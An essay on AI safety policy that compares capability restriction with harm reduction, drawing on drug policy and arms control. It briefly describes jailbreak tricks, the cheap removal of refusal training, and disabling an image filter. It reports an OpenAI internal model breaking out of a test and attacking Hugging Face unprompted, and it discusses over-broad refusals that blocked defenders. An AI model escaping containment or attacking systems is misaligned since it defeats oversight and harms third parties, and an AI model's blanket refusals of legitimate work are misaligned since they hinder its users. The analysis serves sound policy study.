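# Harm reduction and capability restriction in AI safety, and the dispute over exploring dangerous capabilities

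## What the two positions claim

Capability restriction and harm reduction are competing approaches in AI safety to severe harm from the most capable systems, such as help with biological weapons or automated attacks on computer networks. Capability restriction covers any measure that stops developers from building a capability, a model from learning it, or certain people from getting access to it. Supporters of harm reduction expect that the capability will exist and that people will use it, so they try to reduce the resulting damage. The two sides also disagree about whether developers and outsiders should deliberately bring out dangerous capabilities to study them.

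Suppose a company finds, while testing a newly trained language model, that it can guide someone with no laboratory experience through making a known pathogen. The same model helps virology students, vaccine researchers and many people who never ask it about biology. Its help to novices is worrying because lack of skill has held back more attackers than lack of motive has. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) makes this point about extremists, who need no special knowledge to want to cause mass harm but do need it to carry out an attack.

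Someone who favours restriction would limit what the model can do or who can use it. The company could retrain it without the relevant virology, offer it only to vetted laboratories, or shelve it. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, Ben Clifford suggests that if a single misuse of a model could be catastrophic, developers should perhaps not release it until their methods of preventing misuse improve.

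Supporters of harm reduction expect another developer to have an equally capable model before long, and they work on everything else an attacker needs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment, and hands-on know-how that written instructions do not convey. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI to find the gaps. Those measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

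*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that restricting what a model knows about virology may hinder the students and scientists who fight disease. Leaving the knowledge in place, however, requires screening that works and is ready in time.

### Capability, tendency and the other basic terms

A capability is anything a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to, whether or not it normally would. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm, such as providing the pathogen guidance or breaking into computer systems without human direction.

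What a model can do differs from what it tends to do. A chatbot that declines to write a fraudulent email may still be fully able to write it. Clifford describes users who get forbidden material by putting the request in another language or presenting it as a scene in a play, tricks known as jailbreaks. Most developers teach a model to refuse through fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples. Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid that training in several of Meta's Llama models for less than $200. The low price suggests that the training had suppressed the capability without removing it. A model can also use a capability that nobody asked it to use. In July 2026 a leading internal model at OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instruction, as Anton Leicht recounts in *Locked Down*.

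Some researchers would make the distinction a design principle. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate alignment, which they describe as often dependent on context and preference, from capability control, which sets hard limits on what a model may do. These limits have to hold even when someone is trying to get past them ("adversarial elicitation").

Elicitation is a deliberate effort to bring out the most a model can do. Testers rewrite prompts, give the model tools, let it try many times, train it further, or disable its refusals. A tester who asks once and is refused learns something about the model's tendencies but almost nothing about its capabilities. Both camps rely on elicitation to some degree, because developers cannot remove a capability, and hospitals and software companies cannot prepare for it, without knowing it exists.

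Safeguards restrict users' access to capabilities the model still has. They include refusals, filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and monitors that flag or ban users who keep asking. All of these work best when the model runs on the developer's own computers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) anyone can download, run and modify. Users who do so can remove most safeguards. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code, as Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*.

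Uplift is the measured gain in a person's ability to do a harmful task when a model helps. Researchers can give the same task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only the internet, and compare how far each group gets. They need the second group because textbooks and search engines already provide some help. The risk a model adds beyond that is its marginal risk. Researchers now treat uplift as a quantity to measure in its own right, and the full title of *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) refers to a framework for "harmful capability uplift".

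### Harm reduction in drug policy

The term "harm reduction" comes from drug policy. RAND, an American research organisation, described United States policy in *The Psychology of Harm Reduction* (1997) as aiming at "prevalence reduction", meaning fewer people using drugs and ideally none. As HIV spread among people who inject drugs during the 1980s, more and more countries concluded that the virus was a greater danger to individuals and the public than drug misuse, according to *Understanding the crisis in harm reduction funding in Central and Eastern Europe*. Health workers and activists began giving out sterile needles, sometimes illegally.

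A clean needle prevents an injection from passing on HIV or hepatitis, though it does not prevent the injection itself. Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, and supervised consumption rooms, where staff can step in when something goes wrong, work on the same principle. The standard definition of harm reduction, in the International Harm Reduction Association's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2009), is policies that aim primarily to reduce the adverse consequences of drug use "without necessarily reducing drug consumption". A more recent statement with the same title, from Harm Reduction International, counts 93 countries with needle and syringe programmes and 18 with consumption rooms.

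The difference from reducing use fits in one line of arithmetic, which appears in an article by the psychologist G. Alan Marlatt, *Harm Reduction*:

total harm = total use × average harm per unit of use

A government can reduce total harm by lowering either the amount of use or the average harm per use. If a programme halves average harm but causes use to rise by a tenth, total harm still falls by 45 per cent, because 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. Critics say that harm reduction "sends the wrong message", meaning that it encourages use. On this arithmetic, the objection succeeds only if use grows enough to increase total harm, and in this example use would have to more than double.

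Advocates of harm reduction present it as consistent with reducing use. In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), the psychologist Robert MacCoun sets out three strategies: discouraging a behaviour, reducing how often or how much people do it, and reducing the harm it causes. He considers them compatible and offers a framework for combining them. The International Harm Reduction Association likewise says that its approach complements efforts to cut consumption, and it places abstinence at the far end of a scale of goals, as desirable but hard to reach.

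The arithmetic carries over well to AI harms that are numerous and individually small, such as fraudulent emails, where better filtering lowers the damage per message. It fits the pathogen case badly because a single use could account for nearly all the harm. An average over uses is then not very informative, and a defence that stops most attempts may still not be good enough. Another difference is that drug users bear much of the harm themselves, while the victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in the decision.

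### The name in AI writing

No author appears to have proposed a theory of AI safety called "harm reduction". In writing about AI, the phrase usually keeps its medical sense. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models provide safety information to people who use drugs, and a contributor to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2026) proposes judging chatbots' advice about drugs by clinical harm-reduction standards. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) lists Marlatt's article in its references, which suggests some influence of the idea but hardly a doctrine.

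Phrases that sound like "harm reduction" mean other things. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, in Homeland Security News Wire, describes a legal scholar's "harm-centered approach", which would begin with interests such as privacy and physical safety and derive legal duties from them. *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) sets out the AI developer Anthropic's framework for "addressing" harms, which sorts possible effects of its products into physical, psychological, economic and other kinds. Perhaps "harm reduction" has not caught on because, taken literally, it fits almost everyone. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes preventing and mitigating harm as the shared aim of AI safety research, and people who want to stop the building of powerful AI also have that aim.

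Most advocates of harm reduction in AI safety call it "resilience" or "adaptation". Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm society should expect from an AI capability that already exists and has spread to a given extent. They take as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and ask what else society can change. They borrow the distinction between adaptation and mitigation from climate policy, where mitigation means emitting less carbon dioxide and adaptation means adjusting to the warming that happens anyway. They define resilience as the capacity to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, use a simpler definition of resilience from Marchant and Stevens: "the capacity of a system to deal with harm."

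### Arms control and nonproliferation

Capability restriction comes from weapons control. Arms control limits which weapons states build or keep, and nonproliferation limits how many states or groups have them. The model case is nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states count as nuclear powers and the other members agree not to acquire the weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear material. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are the best-known authors to apply the nuclear comparison to AI.

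Kapoor and Narayanan use the same history as a warning. The nuclear regime took decades of diplomacy, continuing expense and even military confrontation. They say it was enforceable, to a point, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and they see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. Advocates of restriction look for one in the specialised chips used to train large models. The United States began restricting exports of these chips to China in October 2022.

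The chemical precedent is more awkward for both sides. Anderljung and Hazell observe that much of the export-control regime connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts access to prohibited chemicals and their precursors, rather than to information about how toxic they are or how to produce them. This is a restriction from arms control, but it closely resembles what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend for pathogens, which is to control the materials and not the knowledge. The American government once tried to apply export controls to software itself by restricting encryption programs, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released one. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions.

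### How far each position goes

The mildest version of restriction keeps a particular capability out of a model and leaves the rest of the model available to everyone. Developers can remove the relevant material from the training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for its image generator DALL-E 2. They can also try to remove the capability from a trained model, a technique known as unlearning. In the pathogen case, the public would get a model with less knowledge of virology.

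A stricter version keeps the whole model from some people. A developer can check customers' identities or offer the model only through an interface it controls, and governments can require licences or prohibit open-weight releases. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release after finding that it could uncover thousands of flaws in operating systems and web browsers. It gave access to about 50 organisations that manage critical infrastructure so they could fix the flaws first, and the White House objected when the company wanted to admit more, according to Westword's *White House Wants to Vet Powerful AI Models for Risks*. Anthropic later announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations.

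The strictest version of capability restriction is not to build the system at all. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for closing "the gates" to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most intellectual work, and to the superintelligence that might follow. This would rule out a whole class of system, so the pathogen capability would disappear along with everything else such a system could do. Aguirre does not oppose AI as such, and much of his essay's subtitle concerns what to build instead.

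Versions of harm reduction differ in how much restriction they keep. The most cautious accepts limited restriction to gain time. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run", and that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. This version and the stricter form of restriction can recommend the same policy for the same model, and the Mythos release is consistent with both. The difference is that supporters of restriction want the limit to last, while supporters of harm reduction treat it as a deadline for preparing defenses.

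In a second version, defence is the main effort and restricting models is mostly a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor urged policymakers to reject nonproliferation, which they consider unenforceable and likely to create single points of failure. They wanted money and attention to go to early-warning systems, protecting researchers and whistleblowers, and helping defenders adopt AI. More cautiously, they also recommended promoting open model releases, though they conceded that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

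The most permissive version would not restrict models at all. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026) comes closest to this view in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, where he argues that broad access gives defenders the tools to secure their own systems and that concentrated power is the greatest risk. He says he would change his mind if he came to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

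Few of these authors fit a single version of either position. Markus Anderljung co-wrote the 2023 case for targeted restrictions on capabilities and was senior author of the 2024 case for adaptation. The two papers are compatible. The earlier one defends restrictions only where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and a targeted intervention exists, and it places them in the Misuse Chain, a sequence that continues through harm to the response. The later one presents adaptation as a complement. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, the policy writer Dean Ball rejects a licensing body for AI because it would concentrate too much power, but he also thinks Mythos showed that a hands-off policy is unlikely to work. Leicht expects governments to take control of the most powerful systems whatever anyone argues, because the security risks are real, and hopes for security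 measures that spread some of the power.

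## Comparing interventions along the path from model to harm

A developer, a government or a potential victim can intervene at several points between the training of a model and the harm that someone does with it. Supporters of restriction and supporters of harm reduction disagree mostly about which of those points deserve the effort.

### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents. In their Misuse Chain, someone acquires the AI and whatever else the misuse requires, then carries out the misuse. This causes harm, and other people respond. An intervention can change the capabilities, mitigate the harm or respond to it.

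*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter companion article by Anderljung and Hazell, follows pornographic deepfakes along the chain. At the capability stage, a company can block its image generator from producing sexual images, and can decline to release the model for download so that users cannot remove the block. Once such images exist, social media platforms can identify them and stop people from sharing them. Afterwards, the company can cut off the user who made them, and the courts can punish people who made explicit images of minors.

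The capability stage covers more than the model. Cloud companies can check the identity of customers who rent computing power, and researchers can decide not to publish a discovery. Someone running a propaganda campaign on social media needs accounts that look authentic, so platforms can ask for identification or charge a small fee. Other measures at this stage leave the misuse possible but make it easier to catch. A developer can watermark a model's text by biasing it towards certain words in a pattern that software detects and readers do not notice, or keep a database of everything the model has written. An attacker may get round the watermark by having another model paraphrase the text, and the database raises privacy concerns.

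Responses can also change the incentives and rules that later attackers face. American law lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student admitted sending them. The federal government's comment portal has since added tests to block automated submissions.

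### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose estimating it with two ratios:

Value Ratio = total harm from misuse ÷ total benefit from use

Targetedness Ratio = percentage cut in the harm from misuse ÷ percentage cut in the benefit from use

(Their prose inverts the second fraction, but their equation and argument both require it as written here.) If the product of the two ratios is more than 1, the harm the intervention prevents outweighs the benefit it destroys. Both sides of the calculation include side effects. For example, shutting academics out of advanced models makes the models harder to scrutinise, while stopping misuse can protect ordinary use. They cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in filtering it.

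Targetedness depends on how well an intervention distinguishes misuse from legitimate use, and developers are badly placed to make that distinction. An attacker and a security consultant might both ask a chatbot for the most effective ways to hack a particular network, but a platform or police force that acts later can see what the person did with the answer. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer mitigation and response where those are enough, and name three conditions that favour restriction.

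One condition is that measures further along the chain work poorly. Their example is nuclear weapons, which are hard to defend against, and no state wants to rely on retaliation. Another is that the harm is large. DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from pictures of people, did so much more harm than good that a restriction would be welcome even if it destroyed all of the application's value. The last is that the restriction barely affects legitimate use. For example, a developer might investigate only users who repeatedly produce suspicious material.

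The paper's abstract joins these conditions with "and", while the companion article says restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" of them hold. The difference matters for a capability that could cause a catastrophe and that nobody knows how to restrict precisely. Read strictly, the abstract would not support a blunt restriction on such a capability, but the article's wording would if the harm were large enough. The article's wording seems closer to what the authors mean, since the article also says that severe harm may outweigh the costs of "fairly blunt" measures.

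### Toxins, images and phishing

Anderljung and Hazell apply this reasoning to three examples, and the argument for restriction is strongest for toxins. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for drug discovery, and reversed the setting that penalised toxicity, essentially by swapping a 1 and a 0. Within hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, the program had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Because chemical attacks can be very severe and are hard to defend against, Anderljung and Hazell would offer such programs only through an interface that filters out highly toxic compounds and logs requests, with an approval process for people developing countermeasures. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined attacker could build a similar program. Anderljung and Hazell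 reply that reducing the number of capable attackers still has some value. They think controls outside AI, such as screening orders at chemical synthesis companies, probably matter more.

They doubt that filtering users' requests works well against harmful images. A user who cannot ask for a violent scene can ask for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid, while a filter might block an innocent request that mentions the breast stroke. They expect most such filters to block more legitimate requests than harmful ones. They are more hopeful about watermarks, and about fingerprints that link an image to one user's copy of the model, because platforms could then label or remove the image and investigators could trace it.

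Spear phishing is sending a victim a personalised message that appears to come from someone trustworthy. A developer can hardly train a model to refuse to write these messages, because they look like ordinary business email. Detecting AI-written text was also unreliable when Anderljung and Hazell were writing. A classifier from OpenAI caught 26 per cent of it and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. Anderljung and Hazell see some use in logging suspicious requests, but they think the most effective measures may be on the receiving side. Software there can check whether a sender's address imitates one of the recipient's contacts, regardless of whether a machine wrote the message.

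Although the paper aims to defend capability restrictions, it relies mainly on other measures against phishing, and perhaps against toxins.

### Adaptation after a capability spreads

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path more finely, into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Restrictions act before development or diffusion. Adaptation acts later, and they call it avoidance if it acts before use, defence if it acts before initial harm, and remedy if it acts before impact.

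Their main illustration is also phishing. A company practises avoidance when it makes its employees' names and contact details harder for attackers to find. Its defences include training staff to recognise suspicious messages and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. Remedy applies once the thief has got in. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the stolen material is less useful to a foreign buyer. For an attack on a power grid, remedy could mean backup generators in hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

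Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to misuse and also to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem efficient, without anyone intending harm. In that case, avoidance could mean requiring trials before anyone automates a high-stakes decision, as regulators do for new medicines.

The two schemes classify some measures differently. Anderljung and Hazell count keeping dangerous chemicals from an attacker as an intervention on capabilities, because the attacker needs the chemicals as well as the AI. Bernardi and colleagues count it as avoidance, a form of adaptation, because it doesn't change the AI. People who all support screening chemical orders may therefore disagree about whether they favour "restricting capabilities". The main dispute is over restrictions on models, which Bernardi and colleagues expect to become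 less effective as training gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a company's claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

### Marginal risk

How much a restriction can achieve depends on what attackers could do without the model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) consider the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk of intentional misuse they add compared with closed models and older technology. Their framework asks an analyst to name the threat and the likely attackers, describe existing risks and defences, and look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst also considers how easily defences could adapt and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published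 studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They conclude that the studies did not by themselves show an increase in risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for finding software flaws. Attackers had long had automated tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had used open models for it successfully. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images. People could already make such images in Photoshop, but a person with no skill can make them on a laptop with an open model adapted to a particular victim. They thought it generally infeasible to stop the models from spreading, and recommended acting against the adapted versions and the distribution of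 the images.

The low estimate for software flaws, from February 2024, was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic's Mythos has since made the last assumption much less reliable, although the company gave defenders access first.

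Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risk against the benefits of release or cover unforeseen risks. The answer also depends on the baseline, since open release looks worse when compared with a closed model that has good safeguards than with one whose safeguards users can easily evade.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes expressing uplift as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the model gives no help. If people could not do the task at all unaided, the ratio is infinite, and the paper recommends the highest level of scrutiny. But the ratio alone does not show how much harm the model adds. A model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent has the same ratio as one that raises it from 5 to 50 per cent, although the second adds fifty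 times as many successes over the same number of attempts.

### When safer use leads to more use

Drug policy offers a warning for anyone who plans to make a dangerous activity safer. The arithmetic in Marlatt's article treats the amount of use and the harm per use as separate factors. Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter split the amount of use in two, in an identity that appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001):

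total harm = harm per use × uses per user × number of users

If each use becomes less harmful, more people may start, fewer may stop, and those who continue may use more often. Economists call this risk compensation. Whether it happens is a factual question, separate from the moral objection that making an act safer condones it.

Studies of car safety suggest that drivers do take more risks when they are better protected, but that this usually cancels only part of the benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, enough to cancel the benefit. According to the Institute of Medicine, later research found that people did speed more but that deaths and injuries still fell. One study estimated that air bags cut deaths by 13.8 to 26.1 per cent, though more pedestrians and cyclists died. Drivers did not measurably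 change their behaviour when they could not see the safety measure, or when it only made crashes less severe.

Harm reduction can also increase harm. In a 2023 working paper, John Cawley and Davide Dragone model a safer substitute for an addictive product, such as e-cigarettes for tobacco. Whether health improves depends on how enjoyable and addictive the substitute is, and on how far it replaces the original. A substitute that mostly attracts people who had been abstaining adds harm.

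The comparison needs some care in AI, because the people who might take extra risks are developers and governments, who could release stronger models sooner because they trust unfinished defences. Better defences give attackers no reason to attack more. Screening DNA orders, which almost no chatbot user will notice, seems less likely to encourage early releases than a widely advertised defence programme.

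Use is also a poor measure of harm. In *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, Caulkins and Reuter (1997) show that hospital emergency visits involving cocaine rose sharply in the United States while surveys found far fewer people using it. Few users need emergency care, so a small group of heavy users can cause most of the harm. The number of people with access to a dangerous model may likewise be a poor measure of the danger if a handful of them account for most of it. Caulkins and Reuter recommend minimising total harm, including harm caused by drug control itself, and treat reducing use as a principal way to do so. They concede that there is no common unit for adding up different harms.

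### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that such a unit exists, that 1,000 people a year each attempt one attack, and that every success does 100 units of harm. If AI raises the success rate from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, successes rise from one to ten a year and harm rises from 100 units to 1,000. The uplift ratio is 10 and the marginal harm is 900 units a year.

A restriction that keeps AI from 70 per cent of attackers leaves 700 people succeeding at the old rate and 300 at the new one. That gives 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 successes on average, and 370 units of harm. A defence that stops 80 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed leaves two successes, or 200 units. With both in place the harm is 20 per cent of 370, which is 74. Now suppose someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, so that every attacker can get AI help:

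| Measures in place | Harm while access is limited | Harm once open copies exist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Restriction | 370 | 1,000 |
| Defence | 200 | 200 |
| Both | 74 | 200 |

The restriction cuts harm by 63 per cent rather than 70 because the attackers it shuts out can still succeed without AI. If AI only doubled the success rate, the restriction would cut harm by 35 per cent, while the defence would still cut it by 80. In the original example, the defence reduces harm more than the restriction only if it stops more than 63 per cent of otherwise successful attacks, and the 80 per cent figure is an assumption. If risk compensation raised the number of attacks by 85 per cent, the defence would leave 370 units of harm, the same as the restriction.

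The example also treats all attackers as alike. The Institute of Medicine cites evidence that unsafe drivers may be the least likely to start wearing seat belts when a law requires it. If the most capable attackers are also the best at evading a restriction, excluding 70 per cent of people will prevent less than 63 per cent of the harm. Defences have the same weakness if attackers can find the hospitals and companies that never installed them.

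### Changing the assumptions

Suppose that one success would be a catastrophe and that only ten people a year attempt it. With no measures, the chance of at least one success in a decade is about 63 per cent. The restriction lowers this to 31 per cent if it lasts the whole decade, the defence lowers it to 18, and both together lower it to 7, which is still alarming. If nobody built the model, unaided attackers would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, or 2 per cent with the defence in place. If no one could make the weapon unaided, not building the model would bring the chance to zero, provided every developer complied. The strictest form of restriction therefore has the most to offer against such weapons, if that condition can be met.

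Next, suppose no defence exists, as Anderljung and Hazell say is nearly true of nuclear weapons. The restriction is then the only measure available, and it prevents 630 units of harm a year until open copies appear. If they appear after two years, it has prevented a total of 1,260 units. It does more good if someone uses the two years to build a defence, since harm then falls to 200 a year and stays there. The dispute is then about whether someone can build a defence before open models catch up. Researchers have tried to measure how long catching up takes.

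Suppose the model also brings legitimate users 10,000 units of benefit a year. The Value Ratio is then 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.1. A restriction that removes 10 per cent of that benefit has a Targetedness Ratio of 63 ÷ 10, or 6.3. The product of the two ratios is 0.63, so the restriction is not worth having. It removes 1,000 units of benefit to prevent 630 units of harm. If it removes only 5 per cent of the benefit, the product is 1.26 and the restriction is worth having. Once the defence is working, the same restriction prevents only 126 units of harm, so it is worth keeping only if it removes less than about 1.3 per cent of the benefit.

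## The argument for defending downstream

In the worked example, defence beat restriction because open copies of the model eventually appeared and because the defence stopped 80 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Supporters of harm reduction argue that the real world is roughly like that.

They describe their approach as defending "downstream", a term safety engineers use for the setting in which people use a system. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers assess a self-driving car against particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas researchers usually test a large language model without a specific use in mind, which the paper calls "upstream" safety. A downstream defence against misuse acts where an attacker tries to use what the model has produced, such as at the victim's inbox or a DNA supplier's order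 desk.

The argument has three premises:

1. Whether a model's output is harmful depends on context that the model cannot see.
2. Any fixed level of capability gets cheaper, until restricting access to it stops working.
3. An attacker with a model's help still has further steps to take, and other people can guard them.

The conclusion is that most of the effort against misuse should go into defences outside models. No author sets the argument out in quite this form. Narayanan and Kapoor provide most of the material on context and the remaining steps, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives the fullest account of falling costs. If models cannot judge context and capabilities keep getting cheaper, restriction will work less well than hoped, but defence is the better investment only if people can guard the remaining steps.

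### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) begin *AI safety is not a model property* with phishing. In small tests of their own, they found that language models can use public information to write persuasive messages to a particular person. Like Anderljung and Hazell, they note that such messages look like any other email. The malicious part is the linked page, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

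An attacker can also divide the work so that no single request looks suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute, list the parts of an attack on a company: scanning social media, picking out employees who post personal details, writing to them, and exploiting their accounts with the stolen passwords. They say none of these tasks is inherently malicious, which is fair for the first three but seems wrong for the last. The plan exists only in the software the attacker uses to combine the tasks.

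Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biology and propaganda. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so to guarantee that a model never helped, developers would have to make it refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading framing separately. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

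Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving the model the missing context would require access to a great deal of personal information about the user, which someone could then steal, and would violate the security principle that a program should have only the access it needs. A more capable model might guess people's purposes better from a conversation, but an attacker still chooses what to show it.

After Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, its security staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Fortune (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was made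 by the Chinese company Z.ai and replaced a model from a leading American company that Hugging Face did not name.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence against restriction in general, because a provider can check who its customers are, which gives it some of the context that the conversation lacks. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes an OpenAI programme that gives qualifying defenders graded access to a version of GPT-5.4 for cybersecurity.

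Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They think it is much easier to identify malicious users after the fact than to build safety into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and may have evidence of intent from a real attack. They call this a notable potential advantage of closed models, although developers in 2024 had published little about how well such monitoring worked.

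### Knowledge that is dangerous in almost any context

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe replied to the 2024 essay with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thinks intervening sometimes makes sense at the level of the model and sometimes at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions. They think developers should train models to refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally gave nonconsensual sexual images of adults as another example, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person consented. They added that refusing to produce any nude images is still a worthwhile tradeoff, and one that many developers make. Refusing to write any emails would be much harder to justify.

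This correction weakens their general claim more than they acknowledge. A model that makes nude images has no more information about context than one that writes emails, yet they favour restricting only the first, because that restriction takes less away from users. Anderljung and Hazell call this balance between preventing misuse and preserving legitimate use the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Few people have a harmless reason to read detailed instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, and most of those who do work in laboratories that could apply for access. A developer could refuse everyone else, without knowing why they asked, and do little harm to legitimate users.

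### OpenAI's move away from blanket refusals

When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, explained the company's new policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). OpenAI would replace "blanket refusals" on sensitive subjects with narrower restrictions on requests likely to cause real-world harm.

The earlier model had refused requests to make a person in a picture look heavier or "more Asian", which unintentionally implied that looking that way was offensive. OpenAI also decided against a complete ban on swastikas, because they appear in educational material, and said it was still working on ways to detect harmful uses. Public figures could opt out of having the model depict them, so the company did not have to decide who was important enough to protect. It chose stricter limits for users under 18.

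Jang's main reason was that companies tend to notice what could go wrong with a new feature and overlook what people lose without it. She acknowledged that some readers would see the change as OpenAI lowering its safety standards.

The company's next change made its models stricter in some cases. Earlier training had taught them either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, say this works badly for biology and cybersecurity, because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one would help an attacker. In training GPT-5, released that August, they penalised answers that broke the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and otherwise rewarded helpfulness.

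OpenAI's summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, compares two models' answers to a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a firework. The older model, o3, treated the request as innocent and answered in full. GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist. OpenAI reports that in its own tests GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, and that its unsafe answers were less severe.

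The firework example is a partial reply to the argument about context. A model that cannot know what a user intends can still estimate how much its answer would help someone with bad intentions. This estimate is useful when more detailed instructions are more dangerous. It does not help with phishing, because the finished email contains nothing dangerous.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

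In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society cannot reliably stop them at present. She disagrees that strict nonproliferation is the only way to manage the risk. Her main target is a paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which proposes keeping catastrophic capabilities from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing the parameters of dangerous models and building in safeguards.

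She objects that the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. She therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any given time, for example how many countries can build them. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage.

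Export controls on chips could help restrict frontier models, because training one may take hundreds of thousands of chips. But they cannot stop someone from running eight graphics processors in a basement. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

She compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first inspectors could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective. Real nuclear technology has not developed like that, which is why she thinks the nuclear comparison misleads people about AI.

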